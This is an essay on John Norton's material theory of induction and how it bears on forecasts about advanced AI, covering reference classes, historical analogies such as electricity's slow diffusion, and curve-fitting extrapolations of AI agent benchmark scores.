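# The material theory of induction and predictions about advanced AI

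## What the material theory of induction says

In the philosophy of science, the material theory of induction holds that an inference beyond the evidence is good because of particular facts about its subject matter, not because it follows a universal rule. John D. Norton proposed the theory in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003). A chemist may generalise from one sample of a metal to all samples because of how chemical elements behave, and a doctor may generalise from some human bodies to others because of how human bodies work. Norton's 2021 book, *The Material Theory of Induction*, defends the view at length with cases from the history of science.

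Predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable than any that exist are inferences of this sort. Nobody has observed such a system, so every claim about what it will do, cost or aim at goes beyond the evidence. Forecasters also disagree about whether any earlier technology resembles it closely enough to serve as a guide. Philosophers of machine learning know the theory, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) cites its treatment of simplicity. But nobody appears to have published a long application of it to AI forecasts, so anyone who wants one has to build it from the cases in chemistry and physics.

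Philosophers have often used "induction" only for enumerative induction, the step from "some As are B" to "all As are B". Norton uses it for any legitimate inference whose conclusion goes beyond what the premises entail, including predicting the next case, inferring a cause from its effects, and judging how strongly some evidence supports a hypothesis. A deductive step, such as the one from "all winters are snowy" to "some winters are snowy", adds nothing to its premise and is safe whatever winters and snow are like. The step from "every past winter here was snowy" to "next winter will be snowy" does go beyond its premise. It is a good inference in a place with a stable climate and a bad one in a place that is warming, and a reader can't tell from the wording which place is meant.

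### Bismuth and wax

Norton sets two inferences side by side:

- Some bismuth melts at 271°C, so all bismuth melts at 271°C.
- Some wax melts at 91°C, so all wax melts at 91°C.

Chemistry textbooks routinely report the melting point of an element from a few measurements. A melting point for wax inferred from a few samples could easily be wrong for other samples, even though the two inferences have exactly the same form and can use the same number of samples. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that whoever could explain such differences would have solved the problem of induction.

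A formal theory of induction holds that an inference is good because it fits a template or calculus that applies everywhere. Arithmetic is the model for such theories, since we can work out that six dozen is seventy-two without knowing anything about the eggs or acrobats being counted. Formal theories include enumerative induction, the advice to infer the best explanation or to draw the simplest curve through the data, and Bayesianism, in which degrees of belief obey the probability calculus and change with new evidence according to Bayes' theorem.

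To rule out the wax inference, a defender of enumerative induction has to add a condition to the template. The condition could be that the As must form a uniform class. But it may not mention bismuth or wax, and Norton argues that "uniform class" then ends up meaning "a class for which enumerative induction works", which is circular. The condition could instead be that A and B must be natural kinds, groupings that exist in nature rather than ones people impose on it. But scientists use their current theories to find out which groupings are natural kinds, so this condition relies on the facts that a formal theory was meant to do without. It also gives no measure of how strong any particular inference is.

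On the material theory, the inference about bismuth is good because samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. No such fact supports the inference about wax, because "wax" is a generic name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which can melt at different temperatures. Norton called a fact that supports an inference in this way a "material postulate" in 2003. The later term is "warranting fact", and the fact's domain is the range of cases over which it holds. The fact about elements has exceptions such as sulfur, which has several solid forms with different melting points, so anyone who generalises from one sample of an element runs a small risk that another sample will have a different form and melting point.

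Norton still accepts familiar methods such as probabilistic reasoning about radioactive decay, DNA matching and casino games, because each of these domains has probabilistic facts to support that reasoning. He objects only to using it as a default where no such facts are in evidence. In a review of *The Material Theory of Induction*, Peden says the theory keeps Bayesianism's sensitivity to context but drops the thesis that probabilities are always the best tool. Peden also points out that physicists can extend Boyle's law from the gas samples they have tested to other gases because of what they know about gases, whereas a naturalist who extends the plumage of some birds to their whole species is relying on a kind of generalization with a bad record, as the discovery of black swans showed.

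### Curie's radium chloride

Bismuth and wax are easy cases because everybody already knows which description to use. The main example in Norton's book shows how much can depend on that choice.

Around 1900 Marie Curie processed several tons of uranium ore residue to obtain a few tenths of a gram of radium. Her doctoral dissertation gave only a few sentences to the crystals of radium chloride, reporting that they looked exactly like those of barium chloride. In 1913 Ernest Rutherford repeated this as a fact about radium salts in general. Two careful scientists had generalised from a tiny amount of the salt to every sample that would ever exist, and neither seems to have thought the step needed defending.

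Enumerative induction cannot explain their confidence, because the specks also shared properties that do not generalise, such as being in Paris and having been prepared by Curie. Most descriptions of a crystal's shape do not generalise either. One grain of table salt may be a perfect cube, but no chemist would infer that every grain is, and in the presence of urea the salt can form octahedra. The crystallographic system, which mineralogists define by a crystal's axes, does generalise. Table salt belongs to the cubic system, with three equal axes at right angles, whatever the shape of the grain. Barium chloride belongs to the monoclinic system, which has three unequal axes, two of them meeting at an oblique angle. Crystallographers took generations to find descriptions of this kind, and many of them long believed that none existed.

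The fact that warrants the inference came out of the same work. René Just Haüy, a French mineralogist working around 1800, supposed that all crystals of a substance consist of tiny building blocks of one shape. If every crystalline substance had a single characteristic form, chemists could deduce the form of all samples from one good sample. But some substances have more than one form. Carbon crystallises as graphite and as diamond, and calcium carbonate as calcite and as aragonite. By Curie's time chemists could say only that a crystalline substance *generally* has one characteristic form, which Norton names the Weakened Haüy's Principle. This principle warrants the inference from the specks to all radium chloride, and it also shows chemists that the inference could fail if radium chloride has a second crystal form.

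Curie avoided most of that problem by saying that radium chloride crystallises like barium chloride. Radium is chemically so close to barium that the two are hard to separate, and chemists knew that salts with analogous compositions tend to form closely similar crystals. If radium chloride had a second crystal form, they could expect barium chloride to have a matching one. Curie's claim would then still hold, while a claim about radium chloride's form alone might not.

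Would a Bayesian do better with this case than someone who merely counts samples? Norton works through an attempt. Let H be the hypothesis that all samples of a salt belong to a certain system, and E the evidence that n samples did. If H is true, E is certain. Suppose that if H is false each sample still has a probability q of showing that system, independently of the others. Bayes' theorem then gives

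P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = (1 / qⁿ) × P(H) / P(not-H)

As n grows, the right-hand side grows without limit as long as q is below 1, and the starting odds P(H) / P(not-H) stop mattering. But Curie had only a few samples. With three samples and even starting odds, the odds on H are 1,000 to 1 if q is 0.1, but only about 1.4 to 1 if q is 0.9. The result depends almost entirely on q, and q depends on how salts with more than one crystal form behave and how often observers misread a crystal, which are questions for a chemist. A Bayesian may fairly answer that such probabilities are meant to include background knowledge. But this means that the theorem alone is not enough to distinguish a strong generalisation from a weak one, and somebody still had to choose "crystallographic system" as the thing to count before the calculation could start.

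### The uniformity of nature

Philosophers in an older tradition looked for one fact that would warrant every induction. Mill proposed that the course of nature is uniform, meaning that what is true in one case is true in all cases of a certain description. He thought the only difficulty was finding that description.

Norton considers that difficulty fatal. The principle is false if taken literally, since winters differ, waxes differ, and crystals of one salt differ in size. A more charitable reading is that nature is uniform in some respects, but that doesn't help a chemist who wants to know whether the melting point of wax is one of them. The chemist can add the respects to the principle (elements are alike in melting point, salts in crystal system), but each addition is a fact about one domain, so the principle is no longer universal. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote in 1953 that every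 version is "either too strong to be true or else too weak to be useful".

More detailed principles have the same problem. In 1948, Bertrand Russell proposed five postulates, one of which denied action at a distance, the influence of one body on another with nothing in between. Norton points out that if all induction needed this postulate, nobody could learn anything by induction in a universe where bodies do act at a distance, which is hard to believe.

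A more general argument underlies these cases. An inductive conclusion goes beyond its premises, so for any pattern of inductive inference one can describe a world in which it regularly fails. Anyone who uses the pattern makes the factual assumption that the actual world is not like that. If someone backs the pattern up with a further rule that also goes beyond the premises, that rule would fail in some worlds too, so relying on it requires another factual assumption. This seems a good argument that induction always depends on facts, but it does not show that those facts must be local. To support that claim, Norton relies largely on the long failure to find a universal fact that would do the job. An opponent could keep looking for one, but until it is found, a forecaster has only local facts to work with.

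Norton (2018) argues in *What Powers Inductive Inference?* that joining all the local facts into one huge conjunction would not provide an alternative to the material theory. The proposal to treat this conjunction as a universal warrant is popular with philosophers, and the conjunction would warrant every good induction. But to use it on bismuth, one would have to find the part about elements and ignore the rest, which the material theory already recommends.

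### Inductive risk

Inductive risk is the danger of accepting a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence and turns out to be false. On a formal theory, we assess this risk by asking how often a rule such as "some, therefore all" leads to the truth across every subject. Nobody knows, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out. On the material theory, we instead examine the fact that warrants the inference. For example, chemists can investigate in a laboratory whether salts like this one ever have a second crystal form, and how often.

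Norton describes this as moving the risk from a schema to a fact. The risk remains, but people can now assess and reduce it, and testing the fact often leads to a better one. Before Antoine Lavoisier and the rise of modern chemistry in the late eighteenth century, it was hard to know which properties of a substance would be the same in all samples. Once chemists could tell elements and compounds from mixtures, they could generalise far more safely, although they had learned no new rule of logic.

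An inductive conclusion can therefore be false for two different reasons. Someone who predicts snow from the record of a stable, snowy climate has made a good inference, even if the winter turns out mild. If the climate is warming, the same record does not warrant the prediction, and would not have warranted it even if it had snowed. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at the climate, not just the outcome.

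As the warranting fact becomes stronger, the remaining risk shrinks, and in the limiting case the inference becomes a deduction. A number puzzle that Norton discusses illustrates this transition. The sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 could continue with the odd numbers (9, 11), the odd primes if 1 is counted as prime (11, 13), or the decimal digits of 359/2,645 (2, 7). Without some idea of where the numbers come from, we have no grounds for choosing.

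Now let them be the distances that a falling body covers in successive equal intervals of time, which Galileo studied in the seventeenth century. Galileo also held that the ratios between these distances come out the same whatever unit of time one uses. Double the unit, and the odd numbers combine into 1 + 3 = 4, 5 + 7 = 12 and 9 + 11 = 20, again in the ratios 1 to 3 to 5. The primes combine into 4, 12 and 24, which is 1 to 3 to 6, so they are out. It is possible to prove that if the ratios survive every change of unit, the distance covered in interval number t must be proportional to

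tᵖ − (t − 1)ᵖ

for some number p greater than 0. A single measured ratio then fixes p. The second distance is three times the first, so 2ᵖ − 1 = 3, which makes p equal to 2, and the formula reduces to 2t − 1, the odd numbers. Given the invariance, the first two distances entail all the others.

Norton recounts that Isaac Newton reasoned in the same way about gravity. If the sun's pull weakens with distance r as 1/rⁿ, the rate at which the long axis of a planet's nearly circular orbit turns determines n. The axis stays fixed, so n is 2.

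Norton emphatically denies that the material theory treats all induction as deduction with a hidden premise, though readers often draw that conclusion from such cases. Most warranting facts include a qualifier such as "generally", so the conclusion can be false even when the premises and the fact are true. When the conclusion does follow deductively, the risk was already taken in accepting the fact. If Galileo had been wrong about the units of time, the law of fall would have lost this support even if the algebra was sound.

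A warranting fact makes an inference good whether or not the person drawing it knows the fact. A smelter who had never heard of elements would have reasoned well in expecting every lump of bismuth to melt at the same temperature. Norton therefore separates the question of which inductive inferences are good from the question of how anyone can know that a particular one is good. An inductive inference is good if a true fact warrants it. Knowing that it is good requires being assured of that fact. This may take long investigation and further inductions, which raise a problem related to David Hume's problem of justifying induction. A forecaster who has only guessed at the warranting fact may have made a good inference, but cannot yet claim that it is good.

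### Some terms from AI, and why its future is hard to predict

Sterkenburg illustrates machine learning with a program that counts sea bass passing an underwater camera. Someone labels photographs as showing a bass or not, and a learning algorithm uses them to produce a rule for sorting new ones. Engineers usually call this rule a *model*. The models behind today's chatbots are also trained on examples, but the examples are mostly text and the models are far larger. *Loss* measures a model's prediction error, which training reduces. For the sea bass program, it could be the share of photographs the model gets wrong, and for a language model it reflects how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, which people use to compare systems.

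Even the sea-bass counter depends on a warranting fact. Low error on the training photographs indicates low error on new ones only under certain conditions, and the standard theory assumes that old and new photographs are independent draws from the same source. Sterkenburg remarks that this already works as a kind of uniformity assumption, and that a shift in the source threatens the result. If the camera is moved to another river, with murkier water and different fish, the old error rate may be no guide to the new one.

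With advanced AI, the model, the tasks and the surroundings may all change at once. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, drawing on more than a hundred experts. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*, progress has come from more computing power, better algorithms and larger and better datasets. But a developer can know how much compute the next model will get without knowing what it will be able to do. The way models acquire new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers", according to the review, as quoted in Computer Weekly.

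Benchmarks close only part of this gap. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* reports that tests before release do not always predict how a system behaves in use, and that a system may solve advanced problems yet struggle with simpler ones. A teacher who watches a student solve a hard problem can usually assume that the student will manage the easy ones, because of how people learn. The same assumption about a model needs its own support, and models' uneven performance counts against it. The reviewers leave open whether progress up to 2030 will slow, plateau or accelerate.

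In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found that expert predictions differed considerably from one another and looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. The most common forecast put AI 15 to 25 years away. We would expect a pattern like this if the forecasters had no fact that tied their evidence to a date, but the pattern doesn't prove that they lacked one.

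Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent debates about whether artificial general intelligence will transform society depend more on rival philosophies of technological change than on the technologies themselves. If so, two forecasters could agree about every benchmark score and still expect different futures, because one generalises from technologies that took decades to change daily life and the other from technologies that changed it fast. Both generalisations have the form "some technologies did this, so this one will". As with bismuth and wax, that form doesn't show which inference is sound. To choose between the generalisations, the forecasters would have to find out what made the earlier technologies slow or fast.

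## Testing a historical precedent before accepting or rejecting it

Some people doubt that forecasters can learn anything about advanced AI from earlier technologies. They reason that if no past case closely resembles it, nobody can infer anything about it from the past. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) defend a careful version of this argument that applies only to the prediction that AI will cause human extinction.

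### The demand for a reference class

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start with the example of an insurer, who estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, perhaps those in the same city, and can narrow the group by age or type of car. Forecasters call such a group a *reference class*. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the estimate's accuracy depends on how similar the process behind the new event is to the process behind the old ones. Past coin tosses are a very good guide to future ones. For car accidents, using a different dataset might shift the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to assign to a reference class. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock noted that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

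Human extinction from AI is even less like anything on record. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. They accept that the difference is one of degree, and that past breakthroughs and catastrophes can give qualitative insight, but they reject putting a number on the risk and basing policy on that number.

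A defender of the material theory can accept most of this and still deny that every inductive estimate needs a reference class. Generalising from past instances is only one way to reason inductively, and Norton's second book, *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, lists it as the first of three families. A reference class also needs its own warranting fact. Drivers in one city share roads, weather and traffic, all of which affect accidents. An insurer wouldn't group drivers by whether their surnames have six letters, even with plenty of data, because surname length has no such effect. Insurers can investigate what causes accidents, so the choice of class need not come down to the analyst's intuition, as Narayanan and Kapoor say it does. Their own remark about similar processes also supports choosing a class by shared causes.

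Narayanan and Kapoor's discussion of asteroids supports the material reply. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts changes with their energy. They use this relation to estimate how often an asteroid will cause a global catastrophe, even though nobody has observed an impact that large and the reference class of observed catastrophes is therefore empty. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this works only because asteroids are a purely physical system, and that AI has no comparable model. They may be right, but that is a claim about which facts are available for AI, and the lack of a reference class doesn't establish it.

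Even a reference class with data in it may not support a prediction about advanced AI. The blogger titotal observes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend fitted to deaths from AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's AI rather than the systems people worry about. Forecasters' track records raise the same problem. An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilistic forecasts show who consistently predicts AI progress well. That would help with extinction only if predicting extinction takes the same knowledge as predicting AI progress, and somebody would have to show that it does.

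### Facts of analogy

A forecaster who relies on a single precedent is arguing by analogy. Older logic textbooks gave the pattern like this:

- S1 is P.
- S2 resembles S1 in being M.
- Therefore, S2 is P.

Norton calls this "bare analogy" and lists some of its failures. Depressions on the moon look like seas but hold no water. Light is a wave, as sound is, so physicists wrongly inferred that it must also travel through a medium. Heat flows like a fluid, which led them to think it was a substance that is never created or destroyed. These analogies seemed strong until later discoveries. In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed weighing the similarities between two cases against the differences and asking which of them are causally related to the conclusion. Norton finds no rule in Hesse's work for weighing one against the other.

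Norton replaces the pattern with a *fact of analogy*, a fact true of both cases that warrants carrying a property over from one to the other. This fact has to include something about the new case that is strong enough to support the conclusion, so a similarity between the cases isn't enough on its own.

In 1610 Galileo reported that points of light appeared on the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and then grew until they joined it. On earth the rising sun lights the mountain tops before the plains, and Galileo concluded that the moon has mountains too. The fact of analogy is that the moving dark patches are shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight, as shadows on earth are. The rest is geometry. If a peak first catches the light at a distance d beyond the edge, on a moon of radius R, its height is

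√(R² + d²) − R

For some peaks, d was about a twentieth of the moon's diameter. Since the moon's radius is roughly 1,000 miles, those peaks would be just under five miles high. Galileo's figure was four. The argument hardly depends on the earth. Norton points out that Galileo could equally have used a head turning in a lantern-lit room, where the light reaches the tip of the nose first. Galileo took his inductive risk when he accepted that the patches were shadows. They moved as shadows do, but something else might have produced the same pattern.

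Scientists test important analogies by measurement. The rate at which a fluid in a pipe loses momentum through friction is easier to measure than the rate at which it loses heat, so engineers use the Reynolds analogy to calculate the second from the first. The analogy is loosely that the same mechanism carries both heat and momentum, which the equation f/8 = St makes precise, where f measures friction and St, the Stanton number, measures heat transfer. Experiments showed that the equation holds only roughly for gases in turbulent flow, and fails for liquids and for any fluid in smooth flow.

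In the 1930s, physicists modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid held together by surface tension. John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed the similarities between the two and then the differences, including that quantum mechanics governs the particles in a nucleus while the molecules in a drop behave classically. They then derived predictions from the model and compared them with experiments, rather than trying to weigh the two lists. The model predicted the energy levels of nuclei poorly, but it predicted well the point at which a nucleus becomes unstable and splits. So a precedent can support one conclusion about a new case but not another, even if the two cases differ at a very basic level.

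### Bartha's objection

Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that no universal rule governs analogies, but thinks that Norton's account excludes a lot of respectable reasoning. Scientists often argue well from an analogy when nobody has identified a fact of analogy, when nobody has independent evidence for it, or when it is too vague to support the conclusion. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter. This makes it plausible that a cube has the largest volume among comparable boxes, and a mathematician can see this before finding the general theorem that covers both cases. Bartha says that scientists in such cases are reasoning toward the shared fact rather than from it.

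Bartha's example from physics is an analogy that failed. Nineteenth-century physicists wanted to know why hydrogen emits light only at certain frequencies. George Stokes and George Johnstone Stoney compared the source of the light to a tuning fork or a vibrating string, which also produces only certain frequencies, and expected to find whole-number ratios between the frequencies of the light. They had no evidence for this likeness apart from the analogy itself. Many people found the idea plausible anyway, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, some physicists worked with it for many years. On Norton's account the inference had no warrant, and Bartha counts this against the account.

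Norton (2021), in *Author's responses*, accepts the consequence. Stoney compared the lines to the harmonics of a violin string, but they come from quantum jumps. The supposed fact of analogy was therefore false, and the inference was a fallacy. Norton adds that Bartha describes how scientists discover analogies, whereas the material theory is about what makes an analogical inference good. A scientist need not know the fact that warrants the inference, just as the smelter had never heard of elements.

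The two philosophers are partly discussing different conclusions. Bartha's test is meant only to show that a hypothesis is worth investigating. It requires that at least one of the features that mattered in the old case is known to be present in the new one, and that none is known to be absent. Stoney's hypothesis could pass that test, but physicists investigated it and found that it did not hold. Someone who plans around a forecast needs more than this, so Norton's standard is the right one for them, but it is hard to apply in advance. Norton can call Stoney's inference a fallacy because of physics that came decades later, while a forecaster today, like Stoney, lacks that hindsight. The forecaster can look for the kind of evidence that Galileo had from optics and Stoney lacked, which supports the fact of analogy without relying on the analogy itself.

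### The slow spread of electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a precedent themselves when they turn from extinction to the economy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They argue that the invention of new AI methods, product development, adoption, and wider diffusion each have their own speed limit. This doesn't contradict their essay on extinction, since a precedent can be useful for one conclusion but not another.

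Factories that adopted electric power at first kept the shafts and belts that had carried power to their machines. *AI's three stage revolution* recounts that engineers only later gave each machine its own motor and arranged the factory floor around the flow of materials. Paul David's 1990 paper on the electric dynamo, summarised in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, blamed the delay in economic gains on decades of such reorganisation. A summary of *AI as Normal Technology* dates the motors to the 1880s and the factory productivity gains to the 1920s.

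Electricity took about forty years to make factories more productive, and someone might infer from this that AI will take decades to transform the economy. The inference is good only if some fact covers both technologies. The obvious candidate is that how fast a general-purpose technology transforms an economy depends more on human and organisational change than on technical capability. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make this one of their main theses about advanced AI. They give the example of medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so patients would still have to wait unless people also changed how drugs are tested.

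Some evidence for the candidate fact comes from AI itself. In 2025 slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan reported that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In surveys of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

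These figures are old by the standards of AI, and people may have used the systems little because the systems weren't yet good enough. Radiology is a better test. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Yet projections show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be because radiologists still beat AI at any known ability. If he is right, something other than AI's capability is keeping it from replacing them.

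The thinking models are evidence on both sides. Users' habits kept a useful capability idle for months, as we would expect from the candidate fact. But use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically whether to use a thinking model. A change to the product removed a human bottleneck almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that developers can now put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people immediately, while households once had to wait for computers and internet access to become affordable. They think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because people and organisations still have to learn what to do with the capability.

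*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more serious objection. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that needed brain power, and the post asks what work will be left for them once machines replace brain power too. The objection also applies to the factories, because people had to work out how to redesign them. If advanced AI could plan and carry out a reorganisation, or run a new company that displaces the old one, how fast people learn would matter much less. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, in laws and institutions, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

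Kapoor and colleagues report that AI's performance on open-ended tasks is falling further behind its performance on tasks with easily checked answers, and that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers by leading AI agents. Reorganising a hospital is an open-ended task, so people probably still have to do most of it. The candidate fact therefore has fair support for existing systems, especially in heavily regulated fields. It has much less support for systems that could do the reorganising themselves, since none of this evidence comes from such a system.

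Even if the fact holds for them, it isn't enough to support a forecast of "decades". Like the loose version of the Reynolds analogy, it points to a shared mechanism but gives no numbers. To get from forty years for electricity to a figure for AI, a forecaster would also need to know how much reorganisation AI requires and whether organisations now change faster than they did in 1900. Without that information, the precedent supports only the weaker conclusion that economic effects will lag behind capabilities.

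### "AI is different"

A difference between AI and a historical precedent defeats the precedent only if it makes the fact of analogy false. People who expect faster change often reply that AI is different, which is true but not enough. The moon differs from the earth, and a nucleus from a drop of water, but analogies between them can still hold. If a difference only gives us reason to doubt the fact of analogy, the inference may still be good, but we can no longer claim to know that it is. Bartha's test treats differences in much the same way, counting one against an analogy only if it concerns a feature that was essential in the original case.

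Unlike an electric motor, AI learns from data. This large difference doesn't by itself affect how long a hospital takes to change its procedures. The speed of deployment does matter, because it removes one of the delays that slowed earlier technologies, though it leaves the others. An AI that could take over the work of managers and engineers might make the fact of analogy false for the firms that used it. The fact would still hold for a drug trial that has to last two years because doctors need to see what happens to patients over that time. Shortening the trial would require another way to find out what the drug does, such as a reliable computer simulation, and whether one is possible depends on biology as well as AI.

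Calling the future system superintelligent doesn't answer such questions. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who treat artificial general intelligence as an alkahest, the alchemists' universal solvent, which will dissolve the faults of human institutions. Kapoor and colleagues similarly criticise people who assume that superintelligence will remove every bottleneck. If a forecaster can stipulate that the system will overcome any obstacle, no precedent could count against the forecast, so the forecaster has to say which obstacle the system would remove, and how.

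Those who accept the precedent also can't assume that it holds until someone refutes it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their framework as a "historically grounded default" for thinking about the effects of technology. Norton rejects such defaults. When the philosopher Alan Baker proposed that we accept inductive schemas until we find reasons not to, Norton replied that a default is reasonable only where it mostly gives true results, as with the rule that lightning strikes the tallest object. Otherwise, we have to show that the schema suits the subject. So if neither side can support its claim about what sets the pace of change, the prediction that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, is as unsupported as the prediction that it will spread fast because it is different.

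### Rejecting every precedent

Rejecting all historical precedents would rule out some of the arguments for expecting superhuman AI. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, an introduction to the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that AI will not stop at the human level. They point out that once a task has been automated, computers have generally come to do it far better than people. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

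This precedent also needs a fact of analogy, perhaps that human limitations leave as much room for improvement in most tasks as they do in Go. Narayanan denies this, arguing that most tasks aren't like chess, where people are limited by how much they can compute and a machine can compute far more. In medical research, for example, people are limited by what anyone knows. People can investigate this disagreement task by task. Someone who rejects all precedents on the grounds that AI is unique rejects the argument from Go without finding out whether it is any good.

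Rejecting a historical precedent removes one possible source of evidence but leaves other warrants in place. The law of conservation of energy covers both steam engines and data centres, so we can know that advanced AI will need a power supply without finding a precedent for it. Facts about computation, the cost of chips and the effects of training may also support conclusions about advanced AI, whether or not they justify a numerical probability. If the Industrial Revolution provides no evidence about losing control of AI, that doesn't affect an argument based on how developers train their models, which we would have to judge by what training does.

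## Writing out a prediction so that its warrant can be checked

Forecasts about advanced AI often come as a date or a graph, without the inference behind them. A prediction that AI will do most office work by 2030 could rest on a trend in test scores, on an analogy with earlier software or on a hunch, and a critic who doesn't know which can't tell what to check. Norton offers forecasters no procedure, but his cases from science suggest one:

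1. State the evidence, including who measured it and how.
2. State the conclusion, with a date and a range.
3. Write down the fact that would make the step from the evidence to the conclusion a good one.
4. Describe the evidence in other terms and see whether the same conclusion follows.
5. Say how strong a conclusion the fact allows.

A prediction with a date and a range can fail. "AI will soon do most remote work" fits almost any outcome, but "an AI agent will score at least 90% on this test between March and December 2027" is false if no agent reaches that score in those months. The fact in the third step has to be about the prediction's subject. "Trends usually continue" doesn't qualify because it is another universal rule, and it covers trends that stopped as well as trends that continued.

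The fourth step matters because a conclusion may follow from only one description of the evidence, as with Curie's crystals. On the last step, Norton wrote in 2003 that the fact about elements makes the conclusion about bismuth "most likely" true, meaning that such conclusions have proved true for most of the elements chemists have tested. He added that such a frequency isn't always available. A forecaster may have a fact that supports "higher than now" but not "90% by September".

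### Curve fitting and simplicity

Many AI forecasts extend a curve through past data, and the usual advice is to choose the simplest curve that fits. Norton thinks that appeals to simplicity stand in for facts that people haven't spelled out. For example, someone who finds a single line of bird footprints on a beach concludes that one bird made it, not two one-legged birds hopping in step, because they know how birds live. The same knowledge leads them to conclude that a flock made dozens of criss-crossing tracks, even though a preference for fewer birds would favor one very busy bird.

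People who fit curves often start with a constant, y = a, and then add terms to get y = a + bx, y = a + bx + cx², and so on. Each added term lets the curve pass closer to the data. But measurements contain errors, and a curve with many terms also bends to follow those errors, which statisticians call overfitting. They therefore prefer the shorter formula unless the longer one fits much better.

This advice assumes that somebody has already chosen a suitable scale. Norton generates data from the straight line y = x and then replaces x with z, the angle whose sine is x. The true curve is now y = sin z, which no polynomial in z can match exactly. A fourth-degree polynomial still fits well across the range of the data, but it goes wrong as soon as he extends it beyond that range. An engineer estimating a value between two measurements can use almost any curve that fits, but a forecaster has to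 go past the last measurement, where curves that agreed until then can diverge quickly.

The right scale depends on the process, so an engineer who knows what is weakening a signal can choose the right graph. If a medium absorbs the signal, the signal's strength falls exponentially with distance, and plotting the logarithm of strength against distance gives a straight line. If the signal weakens because it spreads out in space, its strength falls in inverse proportion to the square of the distance, and the plot is straight only when both quantities are on logarithmic scales.

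Facts can also settle which curve to try first. Nineteenth-century astronomers who had spotted a new comet did not begin with a straight line. Newton's law of gravity allows a body moving around the sun three kinds of path, all covered by one formula:

r = L / (1 + e cos θ)

Here r is the distance from the sun, θ is the angle from the point of closest approach, L sets the width of the path and e sets its shape. Astronomers tried a parabola (e = 1) first, because most comets have very elongated orbits that look like parabolas near the sun. If later sightings didn't fit, they tried an ellipse, which means the sun holds the comet permanently, and then a hyperbola, which means the comet will escape. On Norton's account, the "simplest" curve in good curve fitting is the one that suits the process people have reason to think is at work.

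The same astronomers found that planets drift slightly from perfect ellipses. They could fit the drift by letting the ellipse slowly turn, but they treated the fit as tentative until they found the body whose gravity caused the drift. Until then, they could not know how long the fit would last. An AI forecaster who has a well-fitting curve but no process to explain it cannot yet know this either.

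### Three curves through the Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work with software tools, on 240 freelance projects such as product designs, floor plans and animated advertisements. Professionals had already completed each project, taking a median of 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compared the agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

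Suppose someone wants to predict when the best score will reach 90%. The two results are 13 months apart, and three familiar curves pass through both.

- On a straight line, the score gains the same number of points each month: (41.3 − 2.5) / 13 = 2.98. The remaining 48.7 points take 48.7 / 2.98, or about 16 months.
- On an exponential, the score grows by the same proportion each month. Its natural logarithm rises by ln(41.3 / 2.5) / 13 = 0.216 a month, and ln(90 / 41.3) / 0.216 is about 4 months.
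- On a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at 100%, the odds of success grow by the same proportion each month. The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction. Their logarithm rose from −3.66 to −0.35, or 0.255 a month. At 90% it is 2.20, so the wait is (2.20 + 0.35) / 0.255, or 10 months.

The predicted dates are therefore March 2028, March 2027 and September 2027.

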